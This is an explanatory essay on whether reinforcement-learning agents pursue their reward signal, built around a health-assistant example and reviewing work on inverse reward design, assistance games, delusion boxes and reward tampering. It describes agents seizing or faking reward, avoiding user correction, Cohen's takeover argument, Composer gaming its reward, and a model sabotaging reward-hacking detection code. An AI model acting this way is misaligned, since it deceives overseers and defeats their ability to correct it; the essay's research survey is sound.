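MONA accepts the measured reward as given and adds a judgement to it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead has the agent treat the reward as possibly wrong. In its example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She considers only dirt and grass, so her function gives no sensible reward for lava. If the robot later meets lava and follows the function literally, it may drive straight in.

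Inverse reward design assumes that designers usually write reward functions that work well in the situations they are thinking about. In symbols,

P(stated reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where P means probability, ∝ means "is proportional to", and V is how good the resulting behaviour would be, judged by the true reward, in the situations the designer considered. The number β expresses how competent the agent takes the designer to be. The agent then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to work out which true rewards are likely given the one Alice wrote.

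Alice's situations contained no lava, so a reward that severely penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignored it. Her stated reward gives the robot no reason to favour one over the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case among the likely rewards, so it drives around the lava.

The same reasoning could keep the health assistant from using the paint shaker. Suppose the designers tested the assistant when it could only send messages, and the steps recorded always matched the steps walked. Rewarding either one would have led to the same coaching. An assistant that plans for the worst case will then choose coaching, because it earns 8 points whichever the designers meant, while shaking the tracker earns 30 if they meant recorded steps and 0 if they meant walking.

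In simulations where the training maps contained no lava, robots that reasoned this way entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. In another test, new squares looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to another, and the robot went instead to a target that both sensors identified. All the robots did worse when their reward relied on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and could mistake it for a target.

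Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot planning for the worst case will avoid everything unfamiliar, including an unexpected pot of gold. The approach also works only if the true reward, or something close to it, is among the possibilities the robot considers. An assistant that can't represent walking separately from what the tracker records can't infer that its designers meant walking.

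### Asking what she meant

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that a robot in this position should ask its designer questions. The earlier *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an agent a reason to ask. It describes what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a person and an agent both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The agent starts with probabilities for what she might want and updates them as she acts. It doesn't adopt her desires as its own. For example, a robot that sees someone wanting coffee in the morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

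Suppose the user types "improve my fitness". The assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she wants to run a race and a 40 percent chance that she wants to climb the stairs to her flat. If she wants to climb the stairs, she probably has a bad knee that running would hurt. The assistant can recommend running or swimming immediately, or it can first ask which goal she meant. Asking loses 1 point because it takes her time, and she answers truthfully.

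| Plan | Value if she wants a race | Value if she wants the stairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend running | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Recommend swimming | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Ask, then recommend | 9 | 7 | 8.2 |

The assistant asks because asking has the highest average value, so it doesn't need a separate rule telling it to ask. Under two-level adjustment, it might have recommended running and learned of the mistake from her rating after her knee began to hurt. It also stops asking when the answer is unlikely to matter. With these numbers, it recommends running without asking if the chance that she wants the stairs is below about 3.6 percent.

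The person also has a reason to help the agent learn. In an example from the 2016 paper, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. People who understand such a robot should therefore sometimes act to teach it instead of doing what they like best.

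Solving these games exactly takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and removed the need to assume that the person acts perfectly rationally. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to conversation. Its agent weighs the benefit of a question against the user's effort in reading and answering it, much as in the table.

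The calculation also has to include how serious a mistake would be. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that ask questions, scores a robot by its accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 70 percent of the time and never asks scores 0.7. One that is right 90 percent of the time and asks a question every second step scores 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. That ranking makes sense if a mistake means bringing the wrong mug, but not if it means injuring someone's knee.

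### Confident of the wrong goal

To learn what someone wants by observing her behaviour, an agent needs some model of how her wants produce that behaviour. If the model is wrong, more evidence can make the agent more certain of the wrong answer.

Suppose the user's building has a lift. The assistant assumes that people who want to get better at climbing stairs take the lift on 20 percent of their trips, and people training for a race take it on 60 percent. This user takes it every time because her knee hurts. After each trip, the assistant divides the odds that she wants to get better at climbing stairs, rather than train for a race, by three. After three trips, its estimate of the chance that she wants to get better at stairs has fallen from 40 percent to 2.4 percent. When she then types "improve my fitness", the assistant recommends running without asking. After ten trips, it puts the chance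 at about 1 in 90,000.

If the assistant had allowed for bad knees and expected people with her goal to take the lift half the time, the chance after three trips would be 28 percent and it would still ask. In the 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational a simulated robot expected a person to be. The robot did best when it expected her to choose fairly well but imperfectly. It learned nothing from watching her when it assumed that she acted at random. If it assumed she was perfectly rational, many different goals predicted the same behaviour, so it could not tell which was hers.

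Designers can make an agent less certain of its model of people, but it will then ask more questions and learn more slowly. They still can't list every reason someone might have for an action such as taking a lift. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an agent should conclude from one action depends on everything the person might have done in other circumstances and with other goals. The agent never observes most of this, so it has to rely on assumptions about it.

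Tests with simulated users can easily miss this weakness. In the 2026 work on clarifying questions, a prompted language model played the user, and the agent also used a prompted language model to predict what a user with a given goal would say. The agent's model of people therefore probably matched its test users much better than it would match real people.

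## Do trained agents pursue the reward signal or what it measures?

A health assistant rewarded for recorded steps could learn to pursue its user's walking, a high step count on her tracker, or a high number in the part of its own memory that stores the reward. During ordinary coaching all three rise together, so no one can tell from her ratings which one it is pursuing. If it is pursuing the number in memory, better measurements will keep it working for her only until it can change that number directly. Rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains suggest that a capable learner ends up pursuing the reward signal itself, though people who refuse addictive drugs suggest that it need not.

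### How far addiction is a guide

A reward function can work properly but receive false information. A step tracker attached to a paint shaker counts steps nobody took, and saccharin tastes sweet without any sugar. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. They count virtual reality headsets as a real case, since people build them partly to convince their own brains that they are somewhere more interesting.

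A mouse that drinks sweetener is still hungry, and signals from its gut soon teach it to prefer sugar. Unlike the mouse, the assistant has no hunger. If its user stops walking altogether, its reward will fall only if the designers have added another measurement that the shaker doesn't affect.

An electrode or a drug can act on the learning signal itself, raising the reward without achieving anything else. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a machine equivalent, a hypothetical "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations, including its reward, before it receives them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) calls this a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's rats.

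The agent's learning would still differ from that of the drug user in Redish's model, who values the drug more with every dose. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1 and the agent sets its reward to 1 at every step. As the agent learns to expect this reward, its prediction error returns to zero, and with a discount factor γ of 0.9, its value estimate settles at 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. However, the agent has no reason to go back to doing the task without tampering, because that can't be worth more than 10 either.

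Drug users also face limits on how much they consume. Rats space out their doses of cocaine, and people fall asleep, run out of money or overdose. Software may have no such limit, because a program can return the maximum reward at every step for as long as the computer runs. Ring and Orseau add that their agent, unlike a human drug user, keeps its ability to reason and to receive information from the world. Heavy drug use often makes people worse at carrying out long plans, but an agent that has taken control of its reward could plan as well as before.

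The comparison between the rat and the agent is weakest for a shifted target. Cocaine seems to raise a rat's setpoint, so the rat needs more of the drug to reach it. An agent that could change its own target would lower it. If the target is 9 thousand steps and the user walks 4 thousand, the assistant's penalty is the square of the shortfall in thousands of steps, or 25 points, and lowering the target to 4 thousand reduces the penalty to zero. The rat doesn't choose its new setpoint and takes weeks to return to the old one, whereas developers who notice a changed target can restore the original from a backup.

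### The formal case that agents will seize their reward

Ring and Orseau describe an idealised agent that no computer could run. It considers every computable world that fits its experience and picks the action with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. Each reward lies between 0 and 1.

Let P be the probability the agent gives to having a delusion box, and r̄ its average reward if it has one and doesn't use it. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is worth at least P per step, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes that honest work earns the maximum in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

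P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The agent needs to be 67 percent sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and 91 percent sure if it earns 0.9. The argument assumes that the agent has explored enough to become this confident, that using the box carries no penalty, and that nothing outside the agent can inspect its instructions to the box.

Changing an agent's goal doesn't necessarily stop it from using the delusion box, which lets it alter its own observations. An agent whose goal is to see certain observations can use the box to show itself those observations. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions can use it to make its observations easy to predict. Of the four types of agent that Ring and Orseau examined, only the one that seeks new knowledge avoids relying on the box, because invented observations teach it little.

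They then let the environment change the agent's program. In a simplified case where the agent could fake its reward but still see the true state of the world, the best reward-maximising agent behaved exactly like one whose only goal was to survive. It received the maximum reward as long as its program stayed intact, so all it had left to do was protect that program, unlike an addict, who may neglect food and sleep.

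*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes an argument that doesn't depend on a delusion box. Cohen explains it with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent, which learns how its actions change the number and tries to raise it.

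Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may depend on the number the box displays, or on the number the camera reads. The agent could test them by briefly holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward would rise, because the camera's reading is what the program actually uses. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would intervene in the supply of its own reward, given six assumptions:

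1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the camera's reading.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that it can probably achieve anything theory doesn't rule out.
6. It can beat less capable opponents in a contest that it is possible to win.

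The danger to people is that an agent can always use more resources to reduce the chance that somebody removes the card or switches off the computer. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues expect such an agent to outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

The third and fourth assumptions depend most on how people build and use the agent. An agent that has seen only chessboards might never consider the computer that runs the game, because a world made only of chess is much simpler to describe. This offers little reassurance about a health assistant, whose work includes charging and replacing trackers. A short-sighted agent also has less reason to test, because one wasted day is a large part of the future it plans for.

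But the list leaves out the premise critics dispute most, which is that the agent chooses actions because it predicts they will bring reward.

### The case that reward only shapes habits

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward usually strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it, rather than becoming the agent's main goal. For example, when someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain. This strengthens thoughts like "the pizza shop is nearby" and actions like reaching for a slice. Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person becomes keener on pizza and friends without coming to care mainly about reward.

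Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to recognise the trash and pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but it has never acted in order to get the button pressed. If it cares about clearing trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would teach the robot to care about pressing the button instead.

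Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner points out that if they applied literally to people, everyone would become a drug addict. If cocaine on the other side of the world brought an enormous reward, the algorithm would pass its value back step by step to the person's front door, and the person would leave to get it. But the guarantee holds only if the learner explores every possibility often enough. People don't, and a robot that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself.

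How much protection this gives depends on how the agent gets its experience. If the health assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of trying the paint shaker on any day, it will take about 2,700 years on average to discover how much reward the shaker brings. But if its developers train it on a million simulated users, it will try the shaker about once per simulated day.

Turner rejects another common argument, that training must select agents that want reward because it selects agents that get a lot of it. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for having descendants and produced people who want many other things. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, and the platform-game agent that ran past the coin had learned to pursue one of those things.

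This is a good answer to the claim that agents want reward by definition, but it doesn't show that they won't come to want it. Turner concedes that some people care strongly about reward, and suspects that most people, unless very hungry, would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without having any than eat pizza without enjoying it.

Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without requiring the agent to predict their consequences. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection by the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. Programs such as AlphaZero search through possible futures for one that scores well. Silver and Sutton's agents would also plan with a model of the world, so it is less certain that Turner's argument applies to them.

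Cohen has argued that some tasks even require an agent to seek reward deliberately. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to use its early attempts to find out what earns points. An agent that learned this strategy from games might use it everywhere. The example shows that a versatile agent will investigate what counts as success. But a person learning a new game does this too, and she usually just tries to score points, without looking for a way to stimulate her own dopamine neurons.

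### People who refuse the drug

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug. This example depends on the value function. The brain's reward function can't respond to a dose that a person hasn't taken, so the value function, which has learned to treat addiction as bad, evaluates the plan to take the drug.

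Suppose she values an evening with friends at 10 and taking the drug at −5, so she goes to see her friends, even though the drug would bring a reward of 30. If someone persuades her to take the drug once, her prediction error is 30 − (−5) = 35. Correcting her estimate by half of that raises the value she assigns to the drug to 12.5, and the next evening she prefers it to her friends. Her refusal is therefore stable only until she first takes the drug. Similarly, Byrnes thinks an agent that short-circuited its own reward once would want to do it again, but that understanding how to do it wouldn't by itself make the agent want to.

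This seems reassuring, since a machine might also turn down the chance to seize its own reward. de Font Reaulx offers a related account of animals in slides from 2026. On this view, reward signals are evidence about value, much as light reaching the eye is evidence about distance, and the mind pursues the value it estimates. Someone who knows that a drug's reward signal is false evidence would therefore have no reason to want that signal.

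Byrnes reads the same example as a warning because he takes the position of whoever wrote the reward function. The person has acted against that function, and someone addicted to opioids who takes naltrexone, which blocks their effects, has even changed how it responds. We approve because we share the person's goals. But suppose the health assistant had learned to value high step counts, and its developers added a penalty for deceiving the user. The assistant could look for a way to block the penalty, much as naltrexone blocks the effects of opioids. An agent able to refuse to seize its reward could use the same ability to refuse correction.

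Byrnes also doubts that people would be safe from an agent that cared about something other than the reward signal. He imagines a reward that arrives whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. The agent would probably come to want the button pressed, and would take control of the button if it could. It might leave the wire behind the wall alone, since cutting into the wall would spoil what it valued, but the owner would still have lost control of the button.

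The comparison with people may also fail for some designs. DeepMind's MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, learns to predict the reward at each step of an imagined plan. If the health assistant did this well enough, it could predict a high reward from the paint shaker before using it, and that prediction would count in favour of using it. A person can also predict that a drug would feel good, but she doesn't automatically act on that prediction.

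### An agent that judges by its present reward function

Designers could try to build the refusal into the agent. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that score every imagined future with their current reward function, even if that function would have changed by then. They trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for programs that could rewrite any part of themselves.

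Suppose the health assistant, which earns one point for every thousand steps its user walks, could replace its reward function with one that gives 1,000 points a day whatever happens. The user would walk 3 thousand steps a day without coaching and walks 8 thousand with it. An agent that counts the reward it will actually receive compares 1,000 points with 8 and replaces the function. An agent that judges both outcomes by its present function compares 3 points with 8, since coaching would stop after the change, and it keeps coaching. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) presents using the present function in this way as a clear design principle that would spare people from guessing which agents are safe.

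The agent might still try to stop its owners from changing its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues show this in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Stepping on the user's square corrects the reward function. Two other squares, one for rocks and one for diamonds, switch that object's reward between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on them.

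| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| It counts the reward it will actually receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both |
| It uses its present reward function and expects its later actions to follow any new one | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It uses its present reward function and plans as if its later actions will follow it too | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

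The agent that avoids the user is the kind Byrnes fears. The agent that collects diamonds has no reason to cause or prevent a change to its reward function. It plans as if the function won't change, and adopts the new one when it does. The disadvantage is that it won't protect the function from accidents or other people either.

For this last agent, the proof requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depend on the state of the world, not on the reward function in force at the time. The first condition can fail in ordinary situations. For example, if other people could inspect the reward function, an agent might change the function to persuade them that it would cooperate.

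An agent that uses its present reward function can still tamper with its sensor. The assistant's present function gives 30 points for shaking the tracker, so the assistant still recommends the shaker. Everitt and colleagues discuss a separate remedy, proposed by Hibbard, in which reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the world. An assistant that has just strapped the tracker to a shaker knows that its user hasn't walked anywhere, so it would earn nothing. This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs accurately, and nobody has shown how to do that in a large neural network.

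Everitt and colleagues also leave open how to write a good reward function. If the function ignores the user's bad knee, an agent that keeps to it will still wear the knee out. Their results describe what an agent would gain from tampering if it pursued the objective its designers gave it, but Turner argues that training may produce an agent that pursues something else.

### Evidence from language models

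Language models write out much of their reasoning, so researchers can check it for signs that the models pursue reward. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied what they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it instead of staying within its assigned task. According to OpenAI, such reasoning increased in tests of alignment, tests of ability and games during part of the reinforcement learning that made o3 and newer models more capable.

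For o3, the increase came before any safety training. The released version scored lower than two earlier versions in *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, and the safety training in between is a likely reason. The effect of safety training may not last, because further training for ability also increased reasoning about reward in models that had already been through safety training.

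An agent can think about a grader without wanting its approval above all else. A programmer who wonders what hidden tests will check may be trying to work out what the client wants. In the discussion around *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay sceptical of their work, the metagaming researchers say that reasoning about graders does no harm in itself, and that the successful reward hacking they observed stayed very low across all the training environments.

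Turner has since listed several possible meanings of a model's statement such as "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in its training text. It may want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. METR concluded in August 2026 that agents that misbehaved in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to learn how the evaluation was scored. That motive is compatible with most of these meanings.

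*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a test that relies less on what a model writes. It defines a reward-seeker as a model that aims at the grader's judgement instead of the behaviour its designers intended. The method uses training to give a model contrasting beliefs about what the grader will reward, because a model that reads the same claims in a prompt may suspect a test. If the model's behaviour follows those beliefs, it is probably aiming at least partly at the grader's judgement, but if its behaviour stays the same whatever it believes about the grader, habit is a better explanation.

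Other results fit Turner's account of habits. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), researchers trained models by reinforcement learning and then gave them written principles that contradicted what training had rewarded, such as a set asking for harmless answers. As training went on, the models followed the principles less and increasingly reinterpreted them to justify what they had learned to do. This is worrying for anyone who wants to correct a model with instructions, but a model can persist in a rewarded behaviour without pursuing the reward.

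Models have rarely tampered with the reward itself when researchers made it easy. Anthropic trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. Models can learn to aim at a grader, however. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained one to do whatever it believed its graders would rate highly, even when it knew that users wouldn't want it. How often models learn this when nobody intends it is still an open question.

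Turner now thinks it more likely than in 2022 that trained agents will pursue the reward signal. The original argument assumed that an agent would form its goals before it knew anything about reward. But a language model has read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that pursues the signal for its own sake.

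According to its investors, the agents that Silver's company plans to build will not be trained on any text. They would have to discover that a reward signal exists, so they should be less likely than a language model to seek reward early on. But they would also plan and learn from far more trial and error, which would give them more chances to discover the signal and make them better able to use what they discover.

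## Does correction arrive before serious harm?

Even a health assistant that never tampers with the tracker can harm its user if its reward function leaves out something she needs, such as a healthy knee. Silver and Sutton rely on people to notice such mistakes and correct them. How much harm she suffers before then depends on how fast the damage grows and how long people take to notice it and fix the reward. If daily walks make her knee a little sorer each week, she can complain after two weeks and recover with rest, but if her first run tears a ligament, any correction will come too late to prevent the injury.

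### When the reward leaves something out

The theorem by Marklund and colleagues covers only fixed rewards. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) also start with a fixed reward, but then work out when updating it would help. In their model, a person values several qualities of the world, and the agent's reward includes only some of them. The qualities compete for limited resources, so the agent can keep increasing the rewarded ones only by reducing the others.

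One of their examples is a feed that recommends posts. Its designer values the feed at the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and community well-being. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Variety and well-being are hard to measure, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, variety and well-being each start at 7, and the agent raises revenue and engagement together.

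| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Agent's reward | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, but the designer gains at first and then ends up worse off than at the start. At first, when variety is at 7, giving up a little of it frees enough attention to raise revenue by about seven times as much. When all four qualities are at 5, the gain in revenue only equals the loss in variety, and after that the designer loses more than they gain from each increase in revenue.

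The omitted qualities in this table stop at 0, which limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit if an omitted quality can fall without limit. Their proof requires two other things:

- The reward always increases with the qualities it covers, and the agent keeps pushing it towards the highest value it can reach.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This can happen, for example, when each quality matters less the more of it there already is.

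The result holds for any learning algorithm, but it doesn't cover rewards with targets, which stop increasing once the agent reaches them. It doesn't provide an estimate of how long the decline takes. If someone stops the agent at the best point, the agent has done only good.

### What regular updating requires

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell next let the person replace the reward at regular intervals or switch the agent off. A designer who checks the feed when all four qualities are at 5 can stop and keep the full 20 points. If she checks when revenue and engagement have reached 6, she loses only about half a point. If she waits until they reach 7, the feed is worth no more to her than it was at the start.

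They prove that updating keeps improving the person's situation, at least until the qualities she cares about most matter equally, under these conditions:

1. At each check, she sees the whole state of the world, including the qualities the reward omits.
2. She knows which qualities now matter most and can write them into the reward.
3. The agent gives up an omitted quality only when this buys more of a rewarded one.
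4. The world changes little between checks.
5. The agent doesn't interfere with the updates.

If the agent could wreck an omitted quality for a negligible gain, it might do unlimited damage before the next check. In the worst case, the person's best option would be to switch it off immediately. Even when all five conditions hold, improvement may stop before reaching the best possible state. To guarantee that state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require the agent to leave every omitted quality unchanged, which they accept is hard to ensure when there are many such qualities and they are unknown.

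### Does two-level adjustment meet the conditions?

The health assistant's user can only rate what she feels and notices, so her satisfaction rating reflects lost sleep but not worn cartilage that doesn't hurt yet. She also gives only one rating a week, which provides the system with little evidence of what now matters most to her.

An assistant that is still learning will also waste some of what she values. If it wakes her at two in the morning and she refuses to get up, she loses sleep without gaining any steps. Training the assistant for longer before release would reduce this waste.

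Ensuring that the world changes slowly between checks is harder, because a small change in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour. With the figures used earlier, an assistant that always chooses the policy with the higher reward nags her at a sleep weight of 1.9 and coaches her honestly at 2.1. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives a more serious example, in which the reward function rewards a means one-twentieth as much as the end it serves. If the agent can reach the end less than once in twenty steps, it earns more reward by staying with the means permanently. Someone reading that reward function might well think the mistake too small to matter.

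Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent doesn't interfere with the updates, but Byrnes expects capable agents to interfere. Their model also doesn't include sensors that give false readings, so it can't show how well updating handles cases like the paint shaker. The theorem supports Silver and Sutton when harm builds up over weeks, the user can feel it, and the agent doesn't resist correction. Even then, the user has to give useful feedback before the damage becomes permanent.

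### More capable agents

In the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, the Pong agent learned to rally indefinitely when its reward stayed fixed, an error anyone watching a game could have spotted. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested what happens to such errors as agents improve. The researchers wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, managing blood glucose and playing a video game. They varied the agents' ability, for example by giving them larger networks or more training. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true goal.

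In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a busy motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic, but agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road because merging would have slowed the many cars already on the motorway. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the stopped car never reached its destination.

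The change was sudden, so developers who had watched only the smaller networks would have had no warning. But they could easily have seen a parked car. The study shows that greater ability can create new errors. It doesn't test whether people would correct them in time, because nobody in the experiment was trying to repair the reward.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports a similar pattern in newer experiments with language models. The models took shortcuts more often as they became more capable, even while they got better at the real tasks. They could apply these shortcuts to new tasks, and researchers could teach the shortcuts to other models.

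But developers can counteract this. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published a test of how often models cheat, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. So a capable model doesn't have to cheat often, at least in the kinds of situations that testers think to create.

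### Errors that users notice and can undo

The company Cursor already trains a coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. It collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from people working with the current version and turns their responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, checks whether it has become worse, and releases the new version. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the whole cycle takes about five hours. In a test on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, while dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and waiting time fell by 10.3 percent.

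Composer also found ways to game its reward. To edit code, it has to call tools that read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with a broken call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. The engineers then began counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too many, and it made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

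This is good evidence for Silver and Sutton's view that people can correct a flawed reward while an agent is in use. But engineers made both repairs. Further training on the existing reward would have made the agent avoid edits even more, so Cursor needed someone to look at the overall figures and work out what was wrong. If a health assistant's weights adjusted automatically to its user's ratings, nobody would do this unless its developers assigned someone.

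The amount of feedback matters too. Jackson and colleagues needed large batches of user feedback to see any progress because the signal was so noisy. The health assistant's developers could get that much feedback by combining ratings from many users, but they would then learn less about what any one user wants.

Jackson and colleagues argue that models find it harder to get away with cheating real users than a simulated test, because users are trying to get something done. Each attempted hack works like a bug report. This is convincing for code that fails when somebody runs it, but a user who doesn't notice a security flaw will probably keep the edit, and the model then gets credit for it. Programmers usually see an edit's immediate effects within the hour and can restore the old code. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to come less often as agents take on longer tasks, though users will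 then be judging a finished result.

Fast releases also spread new mistakes quickly. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that an earlier Cursor system, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. At that rate, a faulty version replaced after five hours would have handled more than 80 million.

### Harm that satisfaction ratings miss

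Social media feeds have long used a form of grounded reward. They measure the consequences of showing a post, such as a reply, a "like" or two minutes spent looking at it. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten such reactions. The company's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with posts in date order.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users in the United States what they thought of the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for them. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers compared these with the ten latest posts from accounts that person followed, and asked about every post in random order.

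The posts the algorithm chose were angrier than the latest posts by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more hostile towards political opponents, and people felt worse about their opponents after reading them. Overall, people wanted to see the algorithm's choices slightly more than the latest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they preferred the latest ones by 0.18.

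Milli and colleagues then simulated a correction like the one Silver and Sutton propose. They took the twenty or so posts each reader had rated and picked the ten that reader most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all of the improvement came from showing fewer posts by the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same.

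Using the ratings therefore corrected part of what readers disliked, but not the effect on people who weren't doing the rating. In another version, the researchers broke ties between posts that readers wanted equally by favouring the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing readers more posts from their own side. However, the researchers had to decide for themselves that hostility mattered, because they couldn't learn this from the readers' ratings.

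This evidence is limited because Milli and colleagues could choose from only about twenty posts per person, half of them selected for engagement, and they measured people's immediate reactions. A 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political groups for up to three months. But that study couldn't show what happens when writers change what they post because the algorithm rewards anger. So it remains unclear how much lasting harm a correction needs to prevent.

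An experiment described by Northwestern University (2026) compared three feeds over two months and about 20 million posts: one based on engagement, one in order of date, and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the site about as much. An upper level that adjusted the feed by users' enjoyment alone would therefore probably not have made this correction.

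Platforms also rarely collect survey answers, so they still mainly optimise for engagement. Milli and colleagues describe research that uses the few answers to work out which kinds of engagement reflect what people want, and other research that checks whether users choose to come back. Both resemble two-level adjustment because they use a rare signal to correct a frequent one. These methods would help a feed serve its readers, but platforms would still need to measure the feed's effects on everyone else.

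### Gaming that correction hides

A user can't complain about cheating she hasn't noticed, and recent language models have cheated in ways that are hard to notice. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model documents explaining how to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from the company's own training, chosen because a model could cheat on them. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. When asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

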